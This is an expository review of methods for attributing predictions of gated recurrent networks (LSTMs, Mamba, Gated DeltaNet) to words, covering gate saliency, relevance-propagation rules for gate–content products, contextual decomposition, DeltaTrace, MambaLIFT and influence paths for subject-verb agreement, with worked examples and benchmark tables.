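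Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of later components changed almost linearly between −1 and +1 on this scale and levelled off below −1. They studied transformers, so LSTM gates may behave differently. The scale is still a simple way to check whether a replacement value is moderate or extreme, as long as the two sentences give the gate clearly different values.

Some recurrent models tie two gates together, so replacing only one creates a combination that the model could never compute. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026), which describes several current recurrent models in terms of LSTM-like gates, notes that Mamba-2 ties its input and forget gates.

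Researchers can also change a gate without setting it to a fixed value. In *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, Mia and Amini (2026) raised every forget gate in the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5 language models to a power $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 2$, a gate of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and one of 0.99 becomes 0.98, so the gates still vary with the text and stay between 0 and 1. The models' written reasoning on a set of maths problems became 12% to 23% shorter, with no detected loss of accuracy. Slower forgetting lengthened the reasoning and lowered accuracy in 17 of 18 settings. This is convincing evidence that the forget gates affect how long these models reason. But the change applied to every token, so it doesn't provide a score for a gate at a particular word.

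### Reading the gate values alone

An older approach measures how open the gates are, without using the class score. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. For each gate, they counted how often its value was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so their memory entries kept information for very long periods. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, and no output gate was always open or always closed. In the first layer, most gate values lay between the two thresholds, and Karpathy and colleagues could not explain why.

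In *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, Li, He and colleagues (2018) found instead that most input and forget gates in a German–English translation model had values around 0.5. The two results may be compatible, because these values come from the first layer of the decoder, and the first layer was also the exception in the earlier study.

In one example sentence, the input gates at the word "wrong" averaged less than 0.5. Li, He and colleagues inferred that the LSTM had left out such words and that this led to bad translations. That doesn't follow from the gate values, because an average of 0.4 could mean that 40% of the entries are fully open, and those may be the ones the translation needs. How much a gate lets through also depends on the content it multiplies.

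They also trained an LSTM whose input and forget gates were mostly close to 0 or 1, and it translated slightly better. Its forget gates were low mainly at function words and clause boundaries, which makes their values much easier to read. But derivatives with respect to the sigmoid's input would be close to zero almost everywhere, because the training method pushes the gates onto the flat parts of the curve.

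Gate values can also agree for uninteresting reasons. *Visual Alignment Constraint for Continuous Sign Language Recognition* (2021) found that the averages of all three gates in a sign language recognition network peaked at similar video frames. The paper calls this puzzling because the gates should have different roles, but notes that they all take the same inputs.

It helps to check a gate's equation before interpreting its plot, because conventions differ between papers. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, has an update gate that sets how much of the new state comes from the old state and how much from a candidate state. An update gate near 1 overwrites the old state in Karpathy and colleagues' formula but preserves it in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017).

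Counts of open and closed gates are useful for comparing networks. *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019) used them to show that two training methods led to clearly different gate behaviour. The counts can't explain a decision, because neither the content nor the class score enters the calculation.

Scoring a gate together with the content it acts on can reveal differences that the average gate value misses. In Hegazy and colleagues' model, the average gate on four sample prompts was almost the same in the first round (0.87 to 0.89) as in the sixth (0.88 to 0.91). But on validation text, the ratio of the size of the change the gates let through to the size of the change proposed fell from 0.18 to 0.07.

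### What sets a gate

Hegazy and colleagues also measured how much each of a gate's inputs affects its value. In their model, these inputs are the current state and a fixed "anchor", which is the output of the model's first layers. The current state accounted for 59% of the variance in the gate's value before the sigmoid in the first round and 74% in the sixth. They attribute this increase to the gate's weights, which can amplify the current state more strongly than the anchor.

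The figure for the first round needs careful interpretation because the state starts out identical to the anchor, so the two shares can only reflect two sets of weights applied to the same vector. A second measure gives a very different result for that round. The current state had the larger effect on the gate's pre-sigmoid value at only 0.2% of positions in the first round, compared with 86% in the sixth.

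Both measures explain the gate's value, not the model's prediction. A gate could follow the current state perfectly and still multiply something that has no effect on the next word. Gate saliency, by contrast, relates the gate to the class score but doesn't show why the gate had that value.

In an LSTM, a word's contribution to the forget gate is easy to isolate because the sigmoid's input is a sum, $W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f$. Suppose the word contributes 1.5, the previous hidden state 0.4 and the constant 0.3. The total is 2.2, which gives the forget gate of 0.9 in the worked step. Without the word's contribution, the sum is 0.7, the gate drops to 0.67 and the new memory falls from 1.3 to 0.84. Running the rest of the network with this lower memory and comparing the class score with the original gives the word's effect through this one gate.

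## Dividing credit between a gate and what it multiplies

An LSTM multiplies a gate by its content three times at every word. Scores that are meant to add up to the class score therefore have to divide the credit for each product between two factors. Take a gate of 0.5 and a content of 2, and suppose the class score is simply their product:

$$p = g \cdot s = 0.5 \times 2 = 1$$

Gradient × input multiplies each factor by the output's derivative with respect to it, which is the other factor. The gate and the content therefore both score 1, and their total is twice the output. Erasure to zero gives the same scores, because setting either one to zero removes the whole output. The excess grows with the number of factors. A candidate that passes through an input gate, a forget gate and an output gate is one of four factors in a product. Without the tanh, gradient × input would give each factor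 a score equal to the whole product.

Other rules keep to the total but divide it differently:

| Rule | Gate | Content | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| In proportion to the two values | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Everything to the content | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients raises both factors from zero together, so each gets half the credit. For a gate of 0.5 and content of 2, the proportional rule gives the gate 0.5/2.5 of the output, or 0.2, and the content 2/2.5, or 0.8. These shares depend on the content's scale, which is arbitrary. Doubling the content and halving the next layer's weight would leave the class score unchanged but reduce the gate's share from 0.2 to 0.11.

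Conservation can't decide between the last three rules, since all of them satisfy it.

### Relevance propagation, step by step

Most of these rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues devised for image classifiers in 2015. LRP treats the class score as the output's "relevance" and works backward layer by layer, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed it. Arras, Montavon and colleagues extended it to LSTMs in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017).

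Most of an LSTM consists of weighted sums, $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$. Here each input gets relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ is a stabiliser. Suppose two inputs add 1 and −0.99, so that the sum is 0.01. Without the stabiliser, they would get 100 and −99 times the relevance being divided between them. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the value in the 2017 paper, the factors are about 91 and −90, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ they are about 9.1 and −9. A larger stabiliser makes the scores smaller but also absorbs more of the relevance, so the total falls short of the class score.

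The constant $b_j$ also absorbs relevance, because it doesn't come from any word. Arras and colleagues tried spreading its share over the inputs, which restores the total relevance, but this did slightly worse in their tests.

An activation function such as tanh passes its relevance back unchanged. The calculation does not use the slope of the tanh, so saturation does not drive the scores toward zero.

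In the example from the discussion of gates, the memory entry has an old memory of 2, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of −1. The new memory is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. Suppose the later layers have given this new memory a relevance of 0.65.

1. The linear rule divides the 0.65 between the two terms of the sum. The forget gate's product gets 1.8/1.3 of it, or 0.9, and the input gate's product gets −0.5/1.3 of it, or −0.25.
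2. A rule for products divides each of these between gate and content. If the content takes everything, the old memory gets 0.9 and the candidate −0.25.
3. The tanh passes the −0.25 back to the sum that produced the candidate. Suppose the word added −2.4 to this sum, the previous hidden state −0.9 and the constant 0.3. The word then gets −0.2, the previous hidden state −0.075, and the constant absorbs 0.025.
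4. The hidden state's −0.075 passes through the previous word's output gate to the old memory, which now has 0.9 − 0.075 = 0.825. The same steps then repeat one word earlier.

In a real network each sum has many inputs, but one backward pass still gives the relevance of every word and every hidden unit. A word's score is the sum of the relevances of its embedding dimensions.

The second step is the one in dispute. Arras and colleagues list four rules for it in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. The table gives each factor's share of the product's relevance, with an example in which the gate is 0.5 and the content is −2:

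| Rule | Gate's share | Content's share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the content | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Proportional | $g/(g+s)$ | $s/(g+s)$ | −0.33 and 1.33 |
| Proportional to absolute values | $\lvert g\rvert/(\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert)$ | $\lvert s\rvert/(\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert)$ | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Equal halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

With a content of −0.5, the proportional rule would divide by zero, so it needs a stabiliser of its own.

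### The case for giving the gate nothing

Arras and colleagues proposed the first rule in 2017 with an informal justification. Although the gate gets no relevance of its own, its value already affects the content's score. It determines how large the product is in the forward pass, and therefore how much relevance the product gets from the layer above. Suppose our product of 1 is added to another term of 3. The product then gets a quarter of the relevance. If the gate were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the product would be 0.2 and would get only about 6%.

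The later chapter adds a mathematical argument. Let $a_g$ be the number that enters the gate's sigmoid and $a_s$ the number that enters the content's tanh. Near the actual values, the relevance of the product is roughly

$$R_p \approx c\,\sigma(a_g)\tanh(a_s)$$

where $c$ is a constant. Now find the nearest point where this expression is zero, and use a first-order Taylor expansion from that point to divide the relevance. The sigmoid never reaches zero, so the expression is zero only where $a_s = 0$, and the nearest such point leaves $a_g$ as it is. The gate's term in the expansion contains the change in $a_g$, which is zero. The content's term is $c\,\sigma(a_g)\,a_s$.

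The match is exact only if the content does not pass through a tanh. With a tanh and $a_s = 2$, the Taylor term is proportional to 2, while the relevance to be divided is proportional to tanh(2) ≈ 0.96.

Using "the nearest point" is also a choice. It compares the actual product with a case where the content is missing and the gate is unchanged. The gate can't get credit because it is the same in both cases. It would get some if the comparison also changed the gate.

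The rule is easy to apply. With no stabiliser, it gives the same scores as gradient × input in a network where the gates are held constant and each tanh is replaced by a straight line from zero to its current value.

### When the gate carries the information

Arras and colleagues describe a case where their rule fails. In a simple game, an agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins, which earn a reward only if the agent has already picked up a "Moneybag". An LSTM reads the sequence of states and moves and predicts the final reward.

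The experiment used a simplified LSTM whose candidate depended only on the current input and whose input gate depended only on the network's previous outputs. The memory of the Moneybag could therefore change how the network stored a later coin only by opening the gate. Assigning all the relevance to the content gave the coins a score and the Moneybag none. The proportional rule and the equal split both assigned relevance to the Moneybag and to the moves that led to it, although a little relevance remained at the gates.

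This is one network with an unusual design, and the published comparison shows individual games. In a standard LSTM, the previous hidden state also feeds the candidate, so the rule can credit earlier information through this second route. For example, in their comparison of explanation methods, Arras and colleagues averaged the scores for 213 two-word phrases such as "not good" that a sentiment LSTM had labelled negative. The negation scored 2.5 in favour of "negative" and the positive word scored −1.4, even though the rule gave the gates no credit. The rule misses any part of a word's effect that comes from opening or closing gates for other words.

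### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, took a different approach, in which the products themselves reveal how words interact. Their method, contextual decomposition, scores a chosen word or phrase by splitting every hidden state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The first part, $\beta_t$, comes from the phrase alone, and the second, $\gamma_t$, comes from everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. The cell state has a similar split. At the end of the sentence, multiplying $\beta_T$ by the classifier's weights gives the phrase's contribution to each class score.

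A gate is the sigmoid of a sum, so the method first has to rewrite it as a sum of contributions. As with the Shapley value, each term's contribution is the change it causes when added, averaged over all orders of adding the terms. For example, tanh(1 + 2) = 0.995. The term 1 contributes tanh(1) = 0.762 if it comes first and tanh(3) − tanh(2) = 0.031 if it comes second, for an average of 0.396. The term 2 gets the remaining 0.599. For sums that include a constant, Murdoch and colleagues got better results by always adding the constant first.

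When a gate and its content are both written as sums, their product expands into one product for each pair of terms. Suppose an input gate of 0.8 consists of 0.5 from its constant, 0.2 from the phrase and 0.1 from other words, while the candidate of 0.6 consists of 0.4 from the phrase and 0.2 from other words. The product is 0.48. The phrase gets (0.5 + 0.2) × 0.4 = 0.28. The remaining 0.20 goes to $\gamma$, including the 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 that comes from multiplying the phrase's part of the gate by other words' content.

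The gate has no score here either. A phrase gets credit for opening a gate to its own content, but not for opening one to another word's. Scoring the two words together and subtracting their separate scores can recover that missing effect. Murdoch and colleagues did this for negations in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their interaction scores clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting", whereas the same calculation with erasure left many of both kinds near zero.

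Contextual decomposition can also find a phrase whose sentiment differs from its surroundings. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, while gradients, integrated gradients and erasure all scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. A more systematic test used treebank reviews containing a long phrase whose sentiment was opposite to the review's, and measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient × input 0.61, erasure 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

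These tests mostly measure plausibility. An LSTM that has just read "used to be" may treat "favorite" as a sign of disappointment, in which case the negative score is faithful. Another of the tests compared word scores with the weights of a linear classifier, and the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition and 0.51 for erasure. Arras and colleagues raise a similar objection to this test, that the linear classifier ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use.

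The split is also approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the method can't give a word's exact effect on the label, and that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions adds a further error. The method needs a new forward pass for every word or phrase, so for single words it takes about as much computation as erasure.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

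To compare the methods where the right answer is known, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to do arithmetic. Each step of the input has two slots. In two of the steps, the first slot contains a number the network should use and the second is zero. In every other step, the first slot is zero and the second contains a random number the network should ignore. The network outputs either the sum of the two numbers it should use or the first of those numbers minus the second.

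Each LSTM had one memory cell and 17 weights. Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps. They then tested them on sequences of 13 or 14 steps, where the mean squared error was below 0.0001. A good explanation should give each relevant number a score that rises with its value, or falls with it if the number is subtracted. All other steps should get a score of zero.

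On addition, gradient × input, erasure, contextual decomposition and the rule that favours the content all had correlations above 0.999 with both numbers. The other product rules already failed here. Equal halves had correlations of 0.29 and 0.51, and the two proportional rules between 0.01 and 0.12. On subtraction, two more methods failed:

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of scores on the two numbers |
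|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Everything to the content | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Erasure | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |
| Equal halves | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |
| Proportional to absolute values | 0.01 | −0.23 | 15% |
| Proportional | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |

Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on the order of the numbers, so the network has to use its gates to keep track of which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that erasure failed because the networks had always received two relevant numbers in training and reacted unpredictably when one was missing. Erasing an irrelevant step is just as abnormal, since it leaves both slots at zero, which also never happened in training. That could explain why three quarters of erasure's scores went to irrelevant steps. They suspect that saturated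 gates made contextual decomposition's split into separate contributions inaccurate.

The test suits gradient × input because the correct output is a linear function of the two numbers, so it can't show that the method would work on language. Arras and colleagues treat it only as a minimum requirement. The winning LRP rule did worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, which suggests that larger networks may store some of the numbers' values in the gates, which get no credit under the rule.

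### Removing words from film reviews

The 2017 paper had already compared the content rule with the squared gradient on real text, using the bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Among all the words in the test set, "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully" had some of the highest squared-gradient scores for the class "very positive". The highest LRP scores went to words like "funnier", "charm" and "polished", and the lowest to words like "wrong" and "forgettable". LRP had an advantage in this part of the comparison because squared gradients have no sign. Removing words in order of their LRP scores also changed the network's accuracy more than removing them by squared gradient.

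In 2019 Arras and colleagues extended the removal test to nine sets of scores. They took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and removed up to three words from each. In sentences the network had labelled correctly, they first removed the words with the highest scores for the true class, which should lower accuracy. In mislabelled sentences, they first removed the words with the lowest scores for the true class, which should raise accuracy.

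| Scores used to choose the words | Highest scores first | Lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure, change in probability | 100% | 100% |
| LRP, everything to the content | 97% | 49% |
| Erasure, change in class score | 96% | 50% |
| Contextual decomposition | 92% | 36% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 31% |
| Squared gradient | 35% | −18% |
| LRP, proportional | 15% | 11% |
| LRP, proportional to absolute values | −1% | −1% |
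| LRP, equal halves | −3% | 3% |

On this scale, 0% is the effect of removing random words and 100% is the effect of removing the words chosen by erasure, so the percentages are not changes in accuracy. Erasure is the standard because it scores words in almost the same way as the test, by removing them and observing the output. The content rule's 97% therefore means it found nearly as many influential words as erasure did, with a single backward pass. Random variation in the first column was as large as 16 points, so the top four methods are effectively tied there.

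Squared gradients did worse than random in the second column because their lowest scores go to words that don't matter, rather than to words that are evidence against the label.

The three rules that give the gate a share of the credit were close to useless on both tasks, which is strong evidence against using them in standard LSTMs. It is weaker evidence against giving gates any credit, because the failure may come from how that credit is passed back through the gate. When a gate is near 0.5, the sum entering its sigmoid is near zero. The linear rule divides by that sum, so the terms in it get huge scores of opposite sign. The equal-halves rule splits a single product the same way integrated gradients do, but integrated gradients never divide by that sum.

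### Freezing the gates in Mamba

Recent language models have brought back gated recurrence, and with it the problem of dividing credit between a gate and what it multiplies. In *Mamba* (2023), input-dependent matrices act much like gates. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes how Mamba-2 scales the old state at each step by a decay factor between 0 and 1, much like a forget gate. Another gate multiplies the output of the recurrent part.

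Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, found three places in Mamba where gradient × input scores don't add up to the output. One is the activation function, $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, which multiplies a number by a gate computed from it. At $x = 2$ its output is 1.76, but gradient × input gives 2.18. The other two are the input-dependent matrices and the output gate. The output gate doubles the relevance, as in our product of 0.5 and 2.

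For the first two, they use the LSTM rule in another form. They treat the sigmoid and the matrices as constants in the backward pass, so all the credit goes to the content. For the output gate they give each factor half, by treating half of the product as a constant:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\, z_A z_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{constant}}$$

Here $z_A$ is the output of the recurrent part and $z_B$ is the gate. The same method therefore has two ways of dividing credit. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say that splitting the credit equally better preserves the direction of the gradient, and in their experiments it did better than freezing one of the factors.

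They then replaced input words in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the gap between the two class-score curves. Random relevance scores give a gap near zero. On SNLI sentence pairs, with a 130-million-parameter model, the gap was 0.99 for MambaLRP, 0.67 for a simpler form of LRP, 0.45 for integrated gradients and −0.04 for gradient × input.

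On film reviews, the full method scored 1.98. When each of the three rules was removed in turn, the score dropped to 0.58 without the rule for the input-dependent matrices, but only to 1.72 without the output-gate rule and 1.94 without the SiLU rule. Most of the improvement therefore comes from keeping the gradient out of the decay factors and the other matrices. But freezing them has the same weakness as in the LSTM, because a word that matters only by making the model keep or discard other words gets no credit for that.

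### Comparing two runs

If the right division depends on what the product is compared with, one solution is to make the comparison explicit. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) did this by propagating differences between the actual input and a reference, but they did not design their method for products. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does it for language models.

They run the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with the words to be explained replaced by the end-of-sequence token. The quantity to divide is the difference in the response's log-probability. For a product with values $g_0, s_0$ in the reference run and $g_1, s_1$ in the original run, they use

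$$p_1 - p_0 = \underbrace{\frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}\,(s_1 - s_0)}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{\frac{s_0 + s_1}{2}\,(g_1 - g_0)}_{\text{gate}}$$

Suppose the gate is 0.4 and the content is 0 in the reference run, and the gate is 0.5 and the content is 2 in the original run. The product rises from 0 to 1. Multiplying each factor's change by the other factor's average over the two runs gives the content 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 of the credit and the gate 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. These shares are the averages of the credit each factor gets under the two possible orders of change. If the content changes first, it accounts for 0.8 and the gate for 0.2. If the gate changes first, it accounts for nothing because the content is still zero, and the content then accounts for the full 1.

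Other reference gates lead to other divisions of the same output, still with a reference content of 0:

| Reference gate | Gate's credit | Content's credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

The first row matches integrated gradients from zero, and the third matches the LRP rule that gives the gate no credit. In the last row, the gate was more open in the reference run, so its change reduced the output and the gate gets negative credit. The earlier rules correspond to different assumptions about what the gate's value would otherwise have been, while DeltaTrace takes that value from an actual run of the model.

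DeltaTrace treats activation functions similarly, replacing the slope at one point with the slope of the line joining the two runs. In the saturated example $\tanh(3a)$, the slope at $a = 1$ is 0.03, while the line from $a = 0$ to $a = 1$ has a slope of 0.995. One backward pass combines all these slopes, and the words' scores add up to the measured difference in log-probability.

Liang and colleagues also derived rules for Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer that the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B combines with attention. The layer has one gate that scales the old memory and another that controls how far the memory moves toward a new value. If the memory is a single number, an old memory of 2 and a retention gate of 0.9 leave 1.8. If the new value is 1 and the write gate is 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × (1 − 1.8) = −0.4, and the new memory is 1.4. The write gate multiplies a difference that already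 depends on the retention gate, so credit has to pass through nested products. DeltaTrace divides the credit once for each order of the two runs and averages the results.

DeltaTrace was tested on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with 1,243 examples. The main measure, RISE, is the area under the curve of the response's score as the highest-scoring words are masked in 20 steps, so lower is better. On Qwen3-8B, which uses attention only, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 tasks. On Qwen3.5-9B, it was compared only with FlashTrace, an earlier method for long responses, and did better on 9 tasks. Its largest improvement over FlashTrace on Qwen3-8B was on mathematical problems, where DeltaTrace scored 0.232 and FlashTrace scored 0.349.

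It lost on every task that asked for the values of several keys hidden in a long text, and on one task of tracing a variable through ten assignments:

| Model | Task | DeltaTrace | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2 keys | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 keys | 0.145 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 keys | 0.429 | 0.352 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 keys | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 keys | 0.158 | 0.141 |
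| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 keys | 0.403 | 0.370 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Ten assignments | 0.156 | 0.154 |

A second measure, MAS, also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the drops in the response's score. For Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result on 11 tasks but lost on those with four and eight keys. For Qwen3.5-9B, it had the best result on 12 tasks but lost on the one with eight keys. It was better at finding the sentences that contained the answer. But with eight keys on Qwen3.5-9B, its highest-scoring tenth of the words included only 15% of the relevant text, compared with 11% for FlashTrace.

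The masking test replaces words with the end-of-sequence token, which DeltaTrace also uses as its reference. This gives DeltaTrace an advantage over methods that don't use that token. Only the Qwen3.5-9B results involve recurrent gates. Liang and colleagues compared complete methods, so their results can't show how much the product rule contributed.

### Three factors, and what the shares predict

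Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, tested different product rules within one method. They used VMamba, a Mamba-style image classifier, and split up the difference in class score between an image and a reference image. For two factors, their rule is the same as DeltaTrace's. But VMamba writes a product of three factors to its state: a step size, an input matrix and the content. All three depend on the input.

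Their three-factor rule averages each factor's contribution over all six orders in which the factors can change. If the step size goes from 1 to 2, the matrix entry stays at 1 and the content goes from 0 to 3, the product rises from 0 to 6. The rule assigns 1.5 of that rise to the step size, 0 to the matrix entry and 4.5 to the content. MambaLRP would hold the step size and the matrix constant, and so assign all 6 to the content.

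Using one fixed order of change instead of the average also conserves the total, but the resulting maps had correlations of only 0.83 to 0.85 with the original maps. The choice of reference image mattered much more. Maps made with a black image had a correlation of 0.11 with maps made with a uniform image of average colour.

On 1,000 held-out images, Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with the average colour in order of relevance. MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller of two models, and they scored 3.81 and 3.72 on the larger. MambaLIFT's advantage nearly disappeared when the pixels were replaced with a blurred version of the image. On the smaller model, MambaLIFT took 3.2 seconds per image with its four reference images in one batch, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP.

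They then checked whether the credit given to a gate-like part predicts the effect of changing that part. In each block of the smaller model, they reset the step size and the input-dependent matrices to their reference values and measured the drop in class score. The correlation between this drop and the credit was −0.09, compared with 0.29 for the content. The state's memory across steps received 30% of the total credit, but preventing the model from carrying differences from step to step raised the class score by 29% of that total instead of lowering it.

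A coding error could cause such a mismatch, so they repeated the comparison with a reference almost identical to the image. Credit and effect then agreed to within 0.14%. The shares are accurate for very small changes, but when a gate and its content both change a lot, a share of the total doesn't predict the effect of changing one of them alone.

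## Tracing one word's influence through gates and cell states

The rules for dividing credit merge all of a word's routes through an LSTM's candidates and gates into one score. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, by Kaiji Lu, Piotr Mardziel and colleagues (2020), scores each route separately.

The test case was subject-verb agreement, the rule that "the boy" takes "runs" and "the boys" takes "run". The network was a language model that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia text to score every word in its vocabulary as the possible next word. It had no special training in agreement. It is an LSTM with two layers of 650 units each, and the first layer's hidden states are the inputs to the second.

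### One score for each path

For "The boys behind the tree", the output to explain is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one:

$$q = S_{\text{run}} - S_{\text{runs}}$$

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of the subject's grammatical number, not of the whole word, so they used the midpoint between the embeddings of "boy" and "boys" as a number-neutral reference, $e^0$. They moved the subject in a straight line from $e^0$ to its real embedding $e$ and left every other word unchanged. This is integrated gradients with a reference that removes only the number.

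By the chain rule, the gradient of $q$ is a sum with one term for each path from the subject to the output. Each term is the product of the derivatives along its path, so a path $p$ gets the score

$$A_p = (e - e^0)\cdot\int_0^1 \prod_{(m \to n)\,\in\, p} \frac{\partial n}{\partial m}\; d\alpha$$

where $m \to n$ is one link of the path and the derivatives are those at $e^0 + \alpha(e - e^0)$. The scores of all the paths add up to the difference in $q$ between the real sentence and the neutral one.

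In an earlier example, a small change $\varepsilon$ in a word's embedding had no net effect on the memory, because its effects through the input gate and the candidate cancelled out. The path scores would show both effects, $-0.1\varepsilon$ through the gate and $+0.1\varepsilon$ through the candidate.

When the verb directly follows the subject, each layer has four routes, through the candidate or one of the three gates, so two layers give 4 × 4 = 16 paths. Each extra word adds more because the hidden states feed all the gates at the next step. With three words between subject and verb there are 6,946 paths, and with four, 41,561.

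### The main path

The same path had the highest score on average in every type of sentence. For "The boys behind the tree" it runs as follows:

1. The number of "boys" changes the candidate in layer one.
2. The candidate changes the cell state and then the hidden state of layer one, still at "boys".
3. That hidden state changes the candidate in layer two, which enters layer two's cell state.
4. The cell state holds the change through "behind", "the" and "tree".
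5. At "tree", the cell state changes the hidden state of layer two, which sets the scores of "run" and "runs".

The forget gate multiplies the derivative at every word in step 4, so the gate values affect the path's score. But the subject's number doesn't change any gate along this path. Its effects through gates count towards other paths.

The table gives the main path's share of all the positive path scores:

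| Words between subject and verb | Paths | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Three, as in "near the car" | 6,946 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Four, as in "near the car kindly" | 41,561 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

An equal share among 41,561 paths would be 0.0024%, so the main path's 3% is more than 1,200 times that, but other paths hold the remaining 97% of the positive scores. For plural subjects, the main path outscored a randomly chosen path in 91% to 93% of comparisons, compared with practically all of them for singular subjects.

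A second noun between the subject and the verb influences the verb through a path of the same shape. In "the boy near the cars", the path from "cars" pushes the network towards the wrong verb, while the subject's main path keeps the same share as in "the boy near the car". Lu, Mardziel and colleagues conclude that errors occur when the second noun outweighs the subject, not when the network loses the subject's number. The constant share is weak evidence for this, because it could stay the same even if all the subject's path scores shrank.

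### Two units, found in two ways

In layer two, each unit's cell state passes directly only to the same unit's cell state at the next word. This allowed Lu, Mardziel and colleagues to split the main path into 650 paths, one per unit. Two units stood out, and an ablation study of the same network had already found both. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, had set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured how often it still preferred the correct verb. For sentences like "the boys near the car greet", the results were:

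| Subject | Second noun | Full network | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| Plural | Plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10%. Lakretz and colleagues therefore called 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit. The path scores don't support this division, because both units outscored nearly all the others whether the subject was singular or plural.

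The two findings can both be correct if zero isn't a neutral value for these units, as Lu, Mardziel and colleagues suspected. Earlier plots by Lakretz and colleagues show that unit 988 stores a strongly negative number after a singular subject, while its input gate stays mostly closed after a plural one. Suppose the unit's output is −0.8 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one, and the network multiplies this by −5 when computing the score of "runs" minus that of "run". The unit then adds 4 points in favour of "runs" after a singular subject and nothing after a plural one, so setting it to zero hurts only singular sentences. Compared with the midpoint of −0.4, however, the unit contributes 2 points to the correct verb in both cases.

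The network also defaults to singular verbs, which can make the effects of ablation look one-sided. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, applied a version of contextual decomposition to the same LSTM and kept only what came from the learned constants in its gates and candidates. On sentences like those in the table, these constants alone gave the correct verb for at least 98.8% of singular subjects but at most 7% of plural ones. So the network needs evidence from the subject to choose the plural. This could explain why zeroing unit 776 hurt performance even when both nouns were plural, while zeroing 988 made little difference when both were singular.

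This default is surprising because plural verb forms were over five times as common as singular ones in the training text. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues had suggested that this difference in frequency gives the network a plural default.

The two studies also differ on whether these units matter over short distances. Zeroing either unit hardly affected accuracy on sentences such as "the boy greets", so Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the units carry number over long distances. They found ten other units that carry the number of the most recent noun, and zeroing all ten together reduced accuracy on the short sentences. But units 776 and 988 also have the highest path scores over short distances.

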